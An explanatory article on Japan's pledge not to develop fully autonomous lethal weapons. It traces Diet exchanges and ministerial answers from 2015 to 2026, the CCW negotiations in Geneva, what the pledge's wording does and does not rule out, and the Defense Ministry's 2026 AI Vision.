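# Japan's Pledge Not to Develop Fully Autonomous Lethal Weapons: The Diet Debates and Their Effect on Defence Research

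## What the pledge is and where it came from

The Japanese government says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that are beyond human involvement. Ministers make this pledge in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and diplomats make it at arms control talks in Geneva. The Ministry of Defense repeated it in November 2026 in the Defense AI Vision, its statement of principles for using artificial intelligence (AI).

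In the Japanese text, quoted in 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), the ministry writes that Japan "has stated" that it has no such intention. It was restating an existing position, not making a new commitment. "Beyond human involvement" translates *ningen no kanyo ga oyobanai*, literally "which human involvement does not reach". The sentence appears under a principle on responsible use within the law. A separate principle covers all military AI, from software for sorting satellite images to missiles. It holds that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", whereas the previous policy required only that "human involvement must be ensured", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The pledge, by contrast, covers only weapons that are both lethal and fully autonomous.

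Japan's Ministry of Defense runs the Self-Defense Forces, the country's armed services. Its Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) researches, develops and buys their equipment, so a promise not to develop a weapon applies mainly to ATLA. The ministry's June 2025 research guideline includes a test for AI projects that corresponds to the pledge.

Article 9 of the Constitution renounces war and provides that Japan will not maintain "war potential", which governments since the 1950s have read as permitting forces for self-defence. *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* (Akimoto, 2019) links Diet members' opposition to lethal autonomous weapons with Article 9 and the antimilitarism that followed the Second World War. The government tends to argue from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish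 military targets from civilians and to take precautions. *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (軍縮会議日本政府代表部, 2025), a summary by Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, lists the pledge under the heading of international humanitarian law.

### Lethal autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

The weapons at issue, which diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and campaigners call killer robots, find and attack their own targets once someone has switched them on. States disagreed for more than a decade about what counts as one. There is still no legally binding definition, but on 4 September 2026 the group of government experts that discusses LAWS in Geneva agreed by consensus on a description. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human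 being operating the system". The group excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports.

The description leaves room for dispute. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, compares it with earlier drafts, which required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Under that wording, a weather station supplying data to a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. When networked sensors and computers pass targets to one another and change roles as conditions change, nobody can always say in advance which combination is the autonomous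 weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms that delegations might read differently.

An older vocabulary, which Japan's diplomats used in 2015, sorts weapons by the place of the person in the decision to attack. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic set it out in a report of 2012:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon selects targets and applies force only on a person's command. An example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone whose crew on the ground decides whether to fire.
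- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. An example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships, Japanese destroyers among them, carry as a last defence against incoming missiles.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction.

Akimoto puts fully autonomous weapons in the out-of-the-loop category and wrote in 2019 that none yet existed. The line between these and supervised weapons is less firm than the list suggests. *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察* (川口 2016) explains that the 2012 report also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the operator has no real part in the decision. Phalanx has seconds to stop a missile, so its operator has at most seconds to object. The Israeli Harop, a munition that circles over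 an area and dives onto radar emitters, is also hard to classify. Akimoto lists it among weapons with a human on the loop but describes it as able to attack radar signals without human control.

川口, writing in the journal of the defence ministry's own research institute, went further, arguing that a person might formally remain in the loop but lose control in substance if the machine could process information as well as a human or better. The paper therefore proposed defining LAWS by the machine's capacities. A weapon with "high autonomy" could perceive, learn, judge and act by itself. The government's pledge instead depends on whether there is human involvement, and does not limit the machine's capabilities.

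### The Geneva talks

States discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. Its specific bans and limits are in protocols, each covering one type of weapon and binding only the states that join it. Supporters of a ban on LAWS often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before armies use it. However, 川口 notes that laser incidents had occurred in the late 1980s and that actual weapons had appeared by 1995, so the precedent is imperfect.

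States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in November 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The CCW's consensus rule affected the outcome of its review conference in November 2026. A clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "elaborate" in the early hours of the last night. The United States had argued for a non-binding text. The experts now have until 2028 to produce an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN General Assembly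 can decide by majority, and its disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5 on 29 October to call for negotiations, but that vote could only urge the CCW's members to negotiate.

Japan defends the consensus rule. Its delegation argues, in the 軍縮会議日本政府代表部 summary, that rules will be effective only if the major powers, including those with advanced technology, help make them. The argument has some merit, since a protocol that Russia, China and the United States did not join would not restrain their weapons. But the consensus rule also lets those states control the pace of negotiations. Twelve years after the first expert meeting, no treaty deals specifically with LAWS, and Japan's pledge remains unilateral.

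### First made abroad

Japan made the pledge in Geneva before any member of the Diet had asked about LAWS. On 13 May 2014, at the first CCW expert meeting, Toshio Sano, Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons systems. In Akimoto's account, Sano thanked civil society groups for drawing attention to the humanitarian dangers. In the same speech, he said that Japan would continue researching "non-lethal autonomous technology for defense purposes" and that it valued peaceful uses of autonomy, such as the robots it sent in for search, rescue and surveillance after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster. The delegation included officials from the economy and trade ministry as well as the foreign and defence ministries.

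At the second expert meeting, in April 2015, Japan said that it had no plan to develop fully autonomous weapons and would not develop "robots with humans out of the loop". The delegation added that robotics is dual-use, with civilian and military applications that are hard to separate. A year later, Japan similarly warned in a working paper that the technologies usable for LAWS had a "high affinity" with those under civilian research and development. Akimoto reports that the foreign ministry was wary of a legal ban because it might damage Japan's competitiveness in AI and robotics.

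In August 2018 the delegation told the expert group that Japan would not develop LAWS and that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that many states in the talks used but none had precisely defined. On 25 March 2019 Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa said that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons systems and had no plans to do so, according to Associated Press' *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). The ambassador also spoke of the "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage.

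Japan's refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons hardly changed between 2014 and 2019, but the kinds of autonomous technology it defended did. In 2014 Sano defended rescue robots and non-lethal defence technology. By 2019 Takamizawa was arguing for autonomous weapons, provided that people supervised them. Japan took the same position in its 2024 working paper to the UN, arguing that such weapons reduce human error and require fewer personnel. This position is consistent with the pledge, which never covered weapons under human control, but it meant that Japan's diplomats came to present the pledge together with an argument for building other autonomous weapons.

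Campaigners objected that no treaty backed the pledge. Human Rights Watch observed in 2019 that Japan often said it had "no plans" to acquire fully autonomous lethal weapons and stressed human control, but had not supported negotiations on a new treaty or joined the 29 countries then calling for a ban.

### How the Diet questions ministers

The subject reached the Diet on 14 April 2015, eleven months after Sano's speech and during the second expert meeting in Geneva. From then on, members could ask ministers to state the policy on the record in Japan.

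Most of this questioning happens in committees of the House of Representatives and the House of Councillors. Article 63 of the Constitution obliges ministers to attend when either house requires answers from them. Each member has a block of time and usually asks questions one by one, so they can press a minister on a vague reply. By custom, members tell the ministries beforehand what they will ask, and officials draft the answers. This encourages repetition, because once a ministry has agreed on wording for a delicate subject, the next minister has a strong reason to read it out again.

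Questions in plenary session, before a whole house, are more formal. A party representative reads out a series of questions, often after a policy speech by the prime minister, and the prime minister or other ministers answer from prepared texts. Members have little chance to follow up, but the answers come from the top of the government.

A member can also submit a written question. The presiding officer of the house forwards it to the Cabinet, which under the Diet Act must reply within seven days or explain the delay and say when it will reply. Ministers approve the reply at a Cabinet meeting, so it represents the whole government's position. The reply is more carefully considered than an oral answer, but the member cannot respond to it on the spot.

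None of these answers is law. A statute binds the government until the Diet amends it. A Cabinet decision directs the ministries, and a later Cabinet can replace it without asking the Diet. A written answer states government policy with the Cabinet's collective authority, but it creates no new legal rule. A minister's spoken answer has even less formal weight. Courts would not enforce it, and there is no legal penalty for departing from it.

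Political pressure holds a minister to the pledge. The Diet publishes its proceedings, so a member can read an old answer back to a new minister and ask whether it still stands. Article 66 of the Constitution makes the Cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet, which makes it awkward for a minister to disown a colleague's or predecessor's words.

Such answers can guide policy for decades. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told a committee of the House of Representatives that Japan would not permit arms exports to communist countries, to countries under a UN arms embargo, or to countries involved in conflicts or likely to be. Officials applied those principles through the export licences that trade law already required. Later governments tightened the policy and then made exceptions, and it stayed in place for 47 years. The Cabinet replaced it without a Diet vote on 1 April 2014, six weeks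 before Sano spoke in Geneva.

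## What members asked and what ministers answered

### The first questions, 2015 to 2017

Kazuyuki Hamada, who first raised LAWS in the Diet, sat in the House of Councillors for the Party for Future Generations, a small party to the right of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). On 14 April 2015, during the expert meeting in Geneva, he asked how the government intended to handle the issue there. Minoru Kiuchi, state minister for foreign affairs (a deputy to the foreign minister), replied that countries needed to reach an understanding through exchanges among experts. Hamada then asked how the Ministry of Defense should respond to regulation. In reply, Defence Minister Gen Nakatani described research on unmanned systems, which the ministry hoped would relieve the Self-Defense Forces of some surveillance work and bomb disposal.

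Akimoto, whose 2019 article covers the Diet's exchanges on LAWS up to April of that year, reports no pledge in either answer, though Japan's delegation repeated the pledge in Geneva that same week. Hamada had asked about the talks and regulation, not about Japan's own weapons, and the ministers answered only those questions.

The next exchange on Akimoto's list came two and a half years later, on 1 December 2017, just after the Group of Governmental Experts had held its first meeting. Seiichi Kushida of the Japan Innovation Party raised LAWS in the House of Representatives committee on education and science. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the education and science minister, said that the government supported international regulation of AI for military use. Taken literally, his statement covers far more than autonomous weapons. But his ministry did not conduct arms control talks, and none of the foreign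 or defence ministers in Akimoto's account supported such broad regulation.

The pledge itself came up in the Diet four days later, on 5 December 2017. Kuniko Inoguchi, a member of the House of Councillors from the governing LDP and a former Japanese ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, asked the government to support negotiations on legal regulation under the CCW and suggested a sixth protocol to prohibit LAWS. Masahisa Sato, state minister for foreign affairs, acknowledged that LAWS could affect security and said that Japan had no intention of developing "fully autonomous weapons". Akimoto records no reply on the protocol.

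### Toyama's questions and Komeito's proposal

The most persistent questioner was Kiyohiko Toyama, a member of the House of Representatives from Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner. On 14 February 2018, Toyama asked Defence Minister Itsunori Onodera whether the government planned to develop LAWS. Onodera replied that states had not agreed on a definition but that the ministry "had no plans to develop" such weapons. He added that the ministry would pursue AI for defence equipment to keep personnel safe and lighten their work.

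Toyama raised the subject again on 9 March in the Committee on Foreign Affairs. Toyama said that China was working on AI weapons and that South Korea had already placed an AI-equipped machine gun, the SGR-A1, in the demilitarised zone between it and North Korea. Foreign Minister Taro Kono assured the committee that Japan would not create "completely autonomous weapons that are out of human control". Tatsuo Fukuda, a parliamentary vice-minister of defence, gave a different assurance, that Japan would not develop weapons "which are prohibited by domestic and international laws". Toyama argued that LAWS could bring a third revolution in warfare and that states should regulate them by law before anyone completed one.

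On 18 April 2018, Shinji Oguma of the Party of Hope raised the Safe Schools Declaration, a political commitment by states to protect schools in wartime. Oguma argued that a soldier can recognise a school and hold fire, whereas a killer robot might be unable to follow the declaration's guidelines. When Toyama asked in November about that August's expert meeting in Geneva, Kono said only that Japan would take a positive and constructive part in the talks and work towards a shared understanding.

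Kono sounded more alarmed on 28 January 2019, when he told the Diet that AI could change future wars as fundamentally as gunpowder and nuclear weapons had. On 11 March a Komeito project team gave him a proposal for Japan to lead on international regulation and help states agree within the CCW on something such as a "political declaration" or a "code of conduct". Neither would be legally binding, since a political declaration records what governments jointly affirm and a code of conduct sets out rules they undertake to follow voluntarily. The party's proposal was milder than Toyama's call for legal regulation a year earlier, though "such as" left room for a treaty. It was also easier for the government to accept, because the government considered a binding ban premature.

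On 4 April 2019 another Komeito member, Kaneshige Wakamatsu, argued in the House of Councillors that Japan should contribute actively to regulating LAWS because it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. This argument concerned Japan's standing to lead and did not settle whether the result should be a treaty or a code.

### Three promises

The answers that Toyama received within four weeks in 2018 differ in what they promised. Onodera's "no plans" described the ministry's programme at the time and did not rule out a plan the following year. Onodera had also just said that LAWS had no agreed definition, so it was unclear exactly what the ministry was not planning.

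Kono spoke about the future and gave human control as the criterion. Fukuda's answer depended on the law, which did not specifically prohibit LAWS at the time. It therefore ruled out an autonomous weapon only if the weapon broke a more general rule, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

If it were lawful to use a gun that guards a minefield no civilian can enter and fires at intruders without an operator, Fukuda's promise would allow Japan to develop it, but Kono's would not. The reverse may be true of a missile that a person aims and launches but that is too inaccurate to spare civilians, because it is under human control but may be unlawful.

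Kono's promise is closer to today's pledge, but the government kept Fukuda's as well. In the foreign ministry's summary of its 2024 working paper to the UN, Japan undertakes not to research, develop or operate weapon systems whose use international or domestic law does not permit. This extends Fukuda's answer from development to research and operation, but the law still determines which weapons are excluded.

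Sato's "no intention" in 2017 is slightly firmer than "no plans" because it describes what the government wants, not only what it has scheduled. But Akimoto gives all these answers in English, so some of the difference between the two phrases may come from translation. The difference between human control and legality is too large for translation to explain.

### When the standard sentence settled

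The government's current pledge contains the phrases "no intention", "fully autonomous lethal weapons" and "beyond human involvement". Sato's answer included the first phrase and part of the second, but omitted "lethal". Kono's answer included a version of the third, with "control" instead of "involvement". No answer in Akimoto's account, which ends in April 2019, combines all three.

By the summer of 2024 most of the wording was in place. The Express Tribune's *Japan Rejects Development of Fully Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024), a July news report, described the refusal to develop "fully autonomous lethal weapons" as a policy the government had adopted, and quoted a senior foreign ministry official on the need for human involvement. Kiuchi used nearly the same wording in the Diet in April 2025, and the Defense AI Vision, as 日本時事新聞 quotes it, contains the complete sentence. The wording therefore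 seems to have settled between April 2019 and July 2024, though the exact year is unclear.

In Akimoto's account, the government's answers came from foreign, defence and education ministers and their deputies. Akimoto reports no answer on LAWS from Shinzo Abe, who was prime minister throughout. The later accounts attribute the pledge to the foreign ministry, Kiuchi and the defence ministry, and none attributes it to Abe or to his successors, Yoshihide Suga, Fumio Kishida, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi. A prime minister may still have made the pledge in a plenary answer or approved it in a written one. Accounts of the Diet after 2019 come largely from party publications, which give members' questions more fully than ministers' replies and are no substitute for the minutes.

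### A defence debate without AI, May 2024

LAWS did not come up every time the Diet debated new weapons. On 8 May 2024 Motoko Mizuno of the Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, questioned ministers in a plenary session of the House of Councillors. The bill before the house reorganised parts of the defence ministry and the Self-Defense Forces and allowed the ministry to send staff to the international body that manages the fighter aircraft Japan is developing with Britain and Italy.

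Mizuno asked how many officials would go abroad, what they would do all day and who would own the intellectual property. The party's draft of the speech, *質問全文（案）* (2024), contains no question about AI or autonomous weapons, although Japan and the United States had agreed less than five months earlier to research AI for drones that could fly with the fighter.

One of Mizuno's other complaints is relevant to the pledge, which a Cabinet could also change without a Diet vote. On 5 December 2023, Mizuno had questioned Defence Minister Minoru Kihara in committee about relaxing the rules on arms exports, and had urged the government not to do it by Cabinet decision after the Diet session closed. The Cabinet did so later that month, just after the session ended. Mizuno now asked why it had again settled a matter of constitutional importance without debate in the Diet.

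### Shiokawa, Kiuchi and the AI law of 2025

The pledge came up again in the Diet in 2025, when members debated the government's bill to promote AI research, development and use. Tetsuya Shiokawa of the Japanese Communist Party questioned the bill in the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee. The fullest account is *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, an English-language news service close to the party.

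Shiokawa began with the bill's principles, which called AI an important technology "from a security perspective", then turned to the agreement with the United States. 防衛省 (2023), the defence ministry's notice of the signing on 22 December 2023, describes joint research on AI that lets an unmanned aircraft decide its own actions. The two ministries expected to use the results in drones that work with Japan's next fighter. The notice does not mention weapons, but Shiokawa pointed out that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of Japan's largest defence contractors, had since presented a concept for unmanned aircraft that could carry them. Shiokawa called an armed drone linked to a fighter "exactly a dangerous development".

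Masanori Kegoya, the defence ministry's deputy director general for cyber security and information technology, replied that the ministry had not yet determined what the drone would be able to do. Shiokawa then cited an American drone with an AI pilot, which the US Air Force had designated a fighter that March. Shiokawa said the AI pilot would select targets and perform other tasks by itself under rough human instructions, called it unacceptable for a country with Article 9 to develop such technology jointly with the United States, and demanded a ban on applying AI to deadly weapons.

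Kiuchi, who had answered Hamada ten years earlier and was now minister of state for science and technology policy, replied that the government had no intent to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa objected, "It's not just about fully autonomous or semi-autonomous," and called on the government to declare that it would not use AI for any military purpose.

Shiokawa had a point, because the drone in the example had a person giving it instructions, however rough, and so was not clearly the kind of weapon that the pledge excludes. Kiuchi replied without accepting the proposed ban, explaining why the government opposed it, or addressing the joint research. Inoguchi had also asked for a prohibition, in 2017, and received the pledge in reply, but that request concerned only LAWS, so the same answer left much more of Shiokawa's question open.

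The exchange probably took place on 18 April 2025. Japan Press Weekly reported on 20 April that the committee had passed the bill on the 18th, after a discussion in which Shiokawa spoke. An official copy of the committee's supplementary resolution is dated 24 April, but the vote must have taken place before the report was published. Shiokawa may have spoken at an earlier sitting on the bill, so 18 April is the latest possible date for the exchange.

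The LDP, Komeito, the Constitutional Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party voted for the bill. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it.

In the House of Councillors, the Communist member Satoshi Inoue tried to add a ban on military use to the bill. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) describes the committee meeting of 27 May. Inoue noted that the Ground Self-Defense Force had its first budget for attack drones and that its chief of staff, Yasunori Morishita, had spoken in February of making the force more lethal. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had used the same word after meeting Japan's defence minister. Inoue asked whether the ministry would let the force become more lethal, as Hegseth wanted. Kegoya answered that greater lethality would be "one factor" in reducing Japanese casualties.

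Nakatani in 2015 and Onodera in 2018 had justified new technology by what it would spare Japanese personnel, but Nakatani's examples were surveillance and bomb disposal. Kegoya's answer that spring applied the same reasoning to killing the enemy more effectively. This does not contradict the pledge, but the ministers' case for unmanned systems, made alongside their assurances, now included the weapons that worried the questioners.

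The Cabinet Committee of the House of Councillors attached its own supplementary resolution to the bill the same day. Committees use such resolutions, which are not legally binding, to tell the government how they want it to apply a law. The resolution has 20 points, on subjects ranging from deepfake pornography and copyright to jobs and data centres' electricity use. None mentions weapons or military use. The closest is the first point, in which the committee asks the government to treat human dignity as a precondition of AI development and to promote research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. In point 19, it asks the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers emerge that existing rules cannot handle. A future committee could cite either point in a debate on autonomous weapons. The full house enacted the law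 on 28 May without Inoue's ban.

### From weapons to command systems, 2026

In 2026 Communist members raised the subject of software that helps commanders direct their forces. On 8 July Mikishi Daimon spoke in the House of Councillors special committee on digital society and AI about press reports that the Self-Defense Forces were considering a system from the American company Palantir. According to *米指揮下「専守防衛」逸脱の危険* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, Daimon argued that the system would draw Japan's forces into the American chain of command, and that they might then take part in pre-emptive attacks and abandon the policy of using force only in defence.

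In the House of Councillors Committee on Foreign Affairs and Defence on 1 December, Taku Yamazoe, another Communist, demanded that the government stop introducing AI for command and control. The ministry had published the Defense AI Vision shortly before. *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ* (2026), also in Shimbun Akahata, reports that Yamazoe combined this demand with a call for Japan to lead in making international rules.

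Daimon and Yamazoe objected to a system that recommends targets to an officer because its recommendations may influence whom the forces attack. The pledge does not address their objection, because such a system is not itself a lethal weapon and the officer still decides.

### How far the parties agreed

Akimoto concluded in 2019 that legislators of both ruling and opposition parties supported prohibiting or regulating LAWS, and wrote at one point that "all legislators" had shown opposition to creating the weapons. But Akimoto named only six questioners from five parties, in a Diet of about 700 members, and none of the six was a Constitutional Democrat or a Communist. Members who raise a subject are also more likely to be worried about it than those who stay silent.

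A more limited version of the finding holds up, since no member in Akimoto's account or in the later exchanges argued that Japan should build fully autonomous lethal weapons. This was easy for the parties to agree on because the government had already ruled the weapons out, but they differed on what should follow.

Inoguchi, an LDP member, made the clearest request for a treaty, although the LDP government was unwilling to support one. Toyama also wanted legal regulation, but Komeito settled for measures that need not be binding in its formal proposal. Hamada asked what the government would do but did not propose a rule, at least in Akimoto's summary.

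The Communists wanted more than a ban on LAWS. Shiokawa and Inoue opposed every military use of AI, whether or not a person remained in control, and Yamazoe's 2026 demand also covered systems that do not fire weapons. Reiwa Shinsengumi joined the Communists in voting against the AI law, but that vote alone does not show that it shared their reasons. The four parties that passed the law did not endorse AI weapons by doing so, because the law promotes AI in general.

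The government made the case for more military AI. Nakatani, Onodera and Kegoya all defended new defence technology when members asked about its dangers, and no questioner in these exchanges urged the ministry to move faster.

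## What the wording rules out and what it leaves open

The government explained the pledge most fully outside the Diet, in a working paper that Japan (2024) sent to the United Nations on 24 May 2024, after the General Assembly had asked states for their views on LAWS. In the paper's English text, the pledge covers "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement". The Japanese wording describes the weapons as both "fully autonomous" and beyond human involvement. The English combines these descriptions in one phrase, which suggests that "fully autonomous" adds no separate condition.

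### "No intention to develop"

Japan's pledge states a current intention, which a later government could change. Japan's reasons give some idea of how long it might last. In its 2024 paper, Japan argues that, "at least in the present moment", weapons operating completely without human involvement "have not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance" with international humanitarian law. Better technology could overturn that judgement. Japan also argues that the law can hold only humans to account, so a commander or operator must answer for an attack. That argument is less likely to lapse, because it would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

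The verb "develop" does not cover buying a weapon abroad, using it, or letting an ally keep it at a base in Japan. The defence ministry buys equipment as well as developing it. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) lists research on and acquisition of unmanned systems for intelligence, targeting and attack, with 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems in the 2026 budget. Unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous, since a person can steer a drone by radio. But if a foreign company sold a fully autonomous version, the pledge's wording would not stop Japan from buying it.

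Other statements in the 2024 paper narrow this gap. Japan's separate promise about unlawful weapons covers research and operation as well as development, so it would apply to an imported weapon whose use was illegal. Japan also accepts that states must check the legality of new weapons they acquire or develop. It argues that states must not permit the "development and use" of lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. If Japan bought and used such a weapon, it would comply with the pledge's wording but contradict its own view of what international rules should be.

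None of these statements mentions hosting another country's weapons. The pledge would not cover an American autonomous weapon at an American base in Japan, because Japan would neither have developed it nor be operating it.

### "Lethal" and "fully autonomous"

An interceptor that destroys unmanned drones kills nobody when it works as intended, so Japan could fully automate it without breaking the pledge. The same is true of equipment that jams radar. A missile aimed at a warship is less clear-cut because the target is a machine with people inside. Japan's wording refers to engaging targets "with lethal force", which suggests that the test is whether the force can kill, and a missile that sinks a crewed ship would meet that test.

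The pledge covers only "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, but Japan doubts that anyone can grade autonomy precisely. In the 2024 paper, it describes autonomy as a spectrum and argues that a definition based only on degree is a poor basis for prohibitions. By that reasoning, engineers could not tell from a weapon's software alone whether the pledge excludes it. They would also need to know what people do when the forces use it.

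### What counts as human involvement

Read literally, "completely without human involvement" describes almost no weapon, because engineers design every weapon and somebody switches it on. Japan also wants states to consider human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, and on a broad reading even design and testing might count as human involvement.

A more demanding passage, on weapons that states must not permit, describes fully autonomous lethal weapons as lacking "an appropriate level of human judgment" and as impossible to operate within a responsible chain of command. In the foreign ministry's Japanese summary, these phrases read as an explanation of "beyond human involvement". If so, an officer who presses a start button without understanding what will follow is not sufficiently involved. The English could also mean that Japan would prohibit a weapon only if it lacked human involvement,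 appropriate judgment and a responsible chain of command all at once. Japan's other remarks favour the first, stricter reading, since it wants commanders to have enough information about a weapon to operate it as they intend.

The wording leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate". Japan acknowledges that states use "control", "judgment" and "supervision" in several senses, and that meaningful involvement may vary with the weapon, the operation and future technology.

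### A weapon that the pledge may permit

In the 2024 paper, Japan describes the weapons under debate as ones that, after somebody switches them on, can find, choose and lethally attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It took this description from draft articles it proposed in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 20-kilometre stretch of sea for two hours, attack any landing craft of a certain type, and then disable itself. The commander knows from tests how the drone behaves and has checked that no civilian vessels are nearby. The drone finds a landing craft and attacks it without further human approval. The drone fits Japan's description of the weapons under debate, but the pledge probably does not exclude it. A person decided what it could attack, where and for how long, so it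 does not operate completely without human involvement.

The paper supports this inference. Japan asks which of the weapons that fit the description cannot comply with the law, so it does not assume that none can. For weapons outside the prohibited groups, it recommends limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, along with self-destruction or self-deactivation mechanisms. Such limits are most useful when nobody approves each attack individually.

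The drone would probably also count as a LAWS under the description that the Geneva experts agreed on in September 2026. That description excludes weapons for which a person decides the specific target and the timing, whereas this commander chose only a type of target and a two-hour period. The table compares the drone with other hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Does it fit Japan's 2024 description? | Is it a LAWS under the 2026 description? | Does the pledge exclude it? |
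|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that an officer fires at a chosen warship | No | No | No |
| Drone that picks landing craft within a set area and time | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Drone that hunts people without set limits or a commander's judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interceptor that shoots down unmanned drones by itself | No | Probably not | No |

Japan has not said how large the search area may be or how long the search may last. If the drone roamed an ocean for two months, the commander's original check for civilian ships would be useless by the time the drone attacked. Setting very loose limits would at some point no longer amount to human involvement, but the government has not said how loose is too loose. Shiokawa's objection in 2025 concerned the same gap, since the drone in question acted by itself under rough human instructions.

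News reports sometimes describe the pledge as a refusal of LAWS in general. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, on the ministry's June 2025 research guideline, states that the ministry will not permit research or development of LAWS, in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. This would overstate the pledge, which does not mention research. The landing-craft drone also attacks without human intervention, but humans are involved beforehand.

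Japan's delegation told the Geneva talks in 2018 that Japan would not develop lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies security export controls, observed in 2025 that proposals to ban LAWS are aimed mainly at weapons with a human out of the loop. If "LAWS" means only those weapons, it is nearly right to say that Japan has pledged not to develop LAWS, but under the wider description agreed in 2026, that overstates what Japan has promised.

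### Human involvement in the Defense AI Vision

The ministry's Defense AI Vision of November 2026 describes the human role in more practical terms. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry wants people to do more than check an AI system's output. They are to set the system's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and be able to intervene when necessary.

Checking outputs can be a weak safeguard because an officer who has approved hundreds of correct identifications may approve the next one without looking closely, a tendency called automation bias. The ministry plans to train users and supervisors against it, and wants them to compare AI recommendations with other information. Where AI supports command decisions, people should, as far as possible, be able to see a recommendation's assumptions, sources, confidence and limits. The ministry writes that it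 does not aim for command and control in which AI makes the decisions.

Setting limits and supervising the system increases human involvement if people also keep reviewing each output. If supervision replaces that review, the system may act many times without a person considering each action. The ministry's wording allows either arrangement. The ministry also wants AI to speed up decisions, which will make it harder to keep reviewing each output.

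For weapons, the Vision's requirement for an ability to intervene goes further than the pledge. The commander of the landing-craft drone set its purpose and authority before launch, but under the Vision somebody should also supervise the drone in a way that suits the risk and be able to stop it if necessary. That requires a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. The ministry intends to study how to continue missions when communications fail, and it will have to decide whether an armed drone that loses contact should abandon its mission or continue. According to 日本時事新聞, an implementation plan and a set of priority projects will show which missions need supervision and intervention, and at what stage.

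### Why the government is wary of a treaty

Japan still cites the dual-use nature of the technology as one reason for caution, as it did in 2015. Ichikawa (2026) repeated the point in Geneva in June, in *Statement by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*. In a working paper on military AI, Japan (2025) also warned that treating particular AI technologies as a problem could discourage civilian innovation. This is a good argument against banning a kind of software, but a weaker one against banning a kind of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, did not prohibit lasers in industry or medicine. In its 2024 paper, Japan itself advised discussing weapon systems rather than autonomous technology as such, and a treaty could be limited in the same way.

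The shortage of recruits is another concern. The defence ministry wrote in its July 2024 AI policy that a shrinking and ageing population made it essential to use personnel more efficiently, and that AI might help. Defence Minister Nakatani made the same argument in June 2025 (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). In its budget request for 2027, the ministry listed AI and unmanned systems first and second among nine priorities. A treaty that copied the pledge would still allow Japan to have supervised drones. The government has more reason to fear a treaty that also restricted weapons acting within limits set by a commander, because those could save the most labour.

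The alliance with the United States gives Japan a further motive, although Japan did not cite it in its UN papers of 2024 and 2025. After analysing the US-Israeli war with Iran, the defence ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The Defense AI Vision also aims to make Japan's systems work more closely with those of its allies. If Japan accepted binding limits that the United States rejected, the two forces might have difficulty using the same weapons. The American position on the treaty has been close to Japan's. In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, according to 日本時事新聞.

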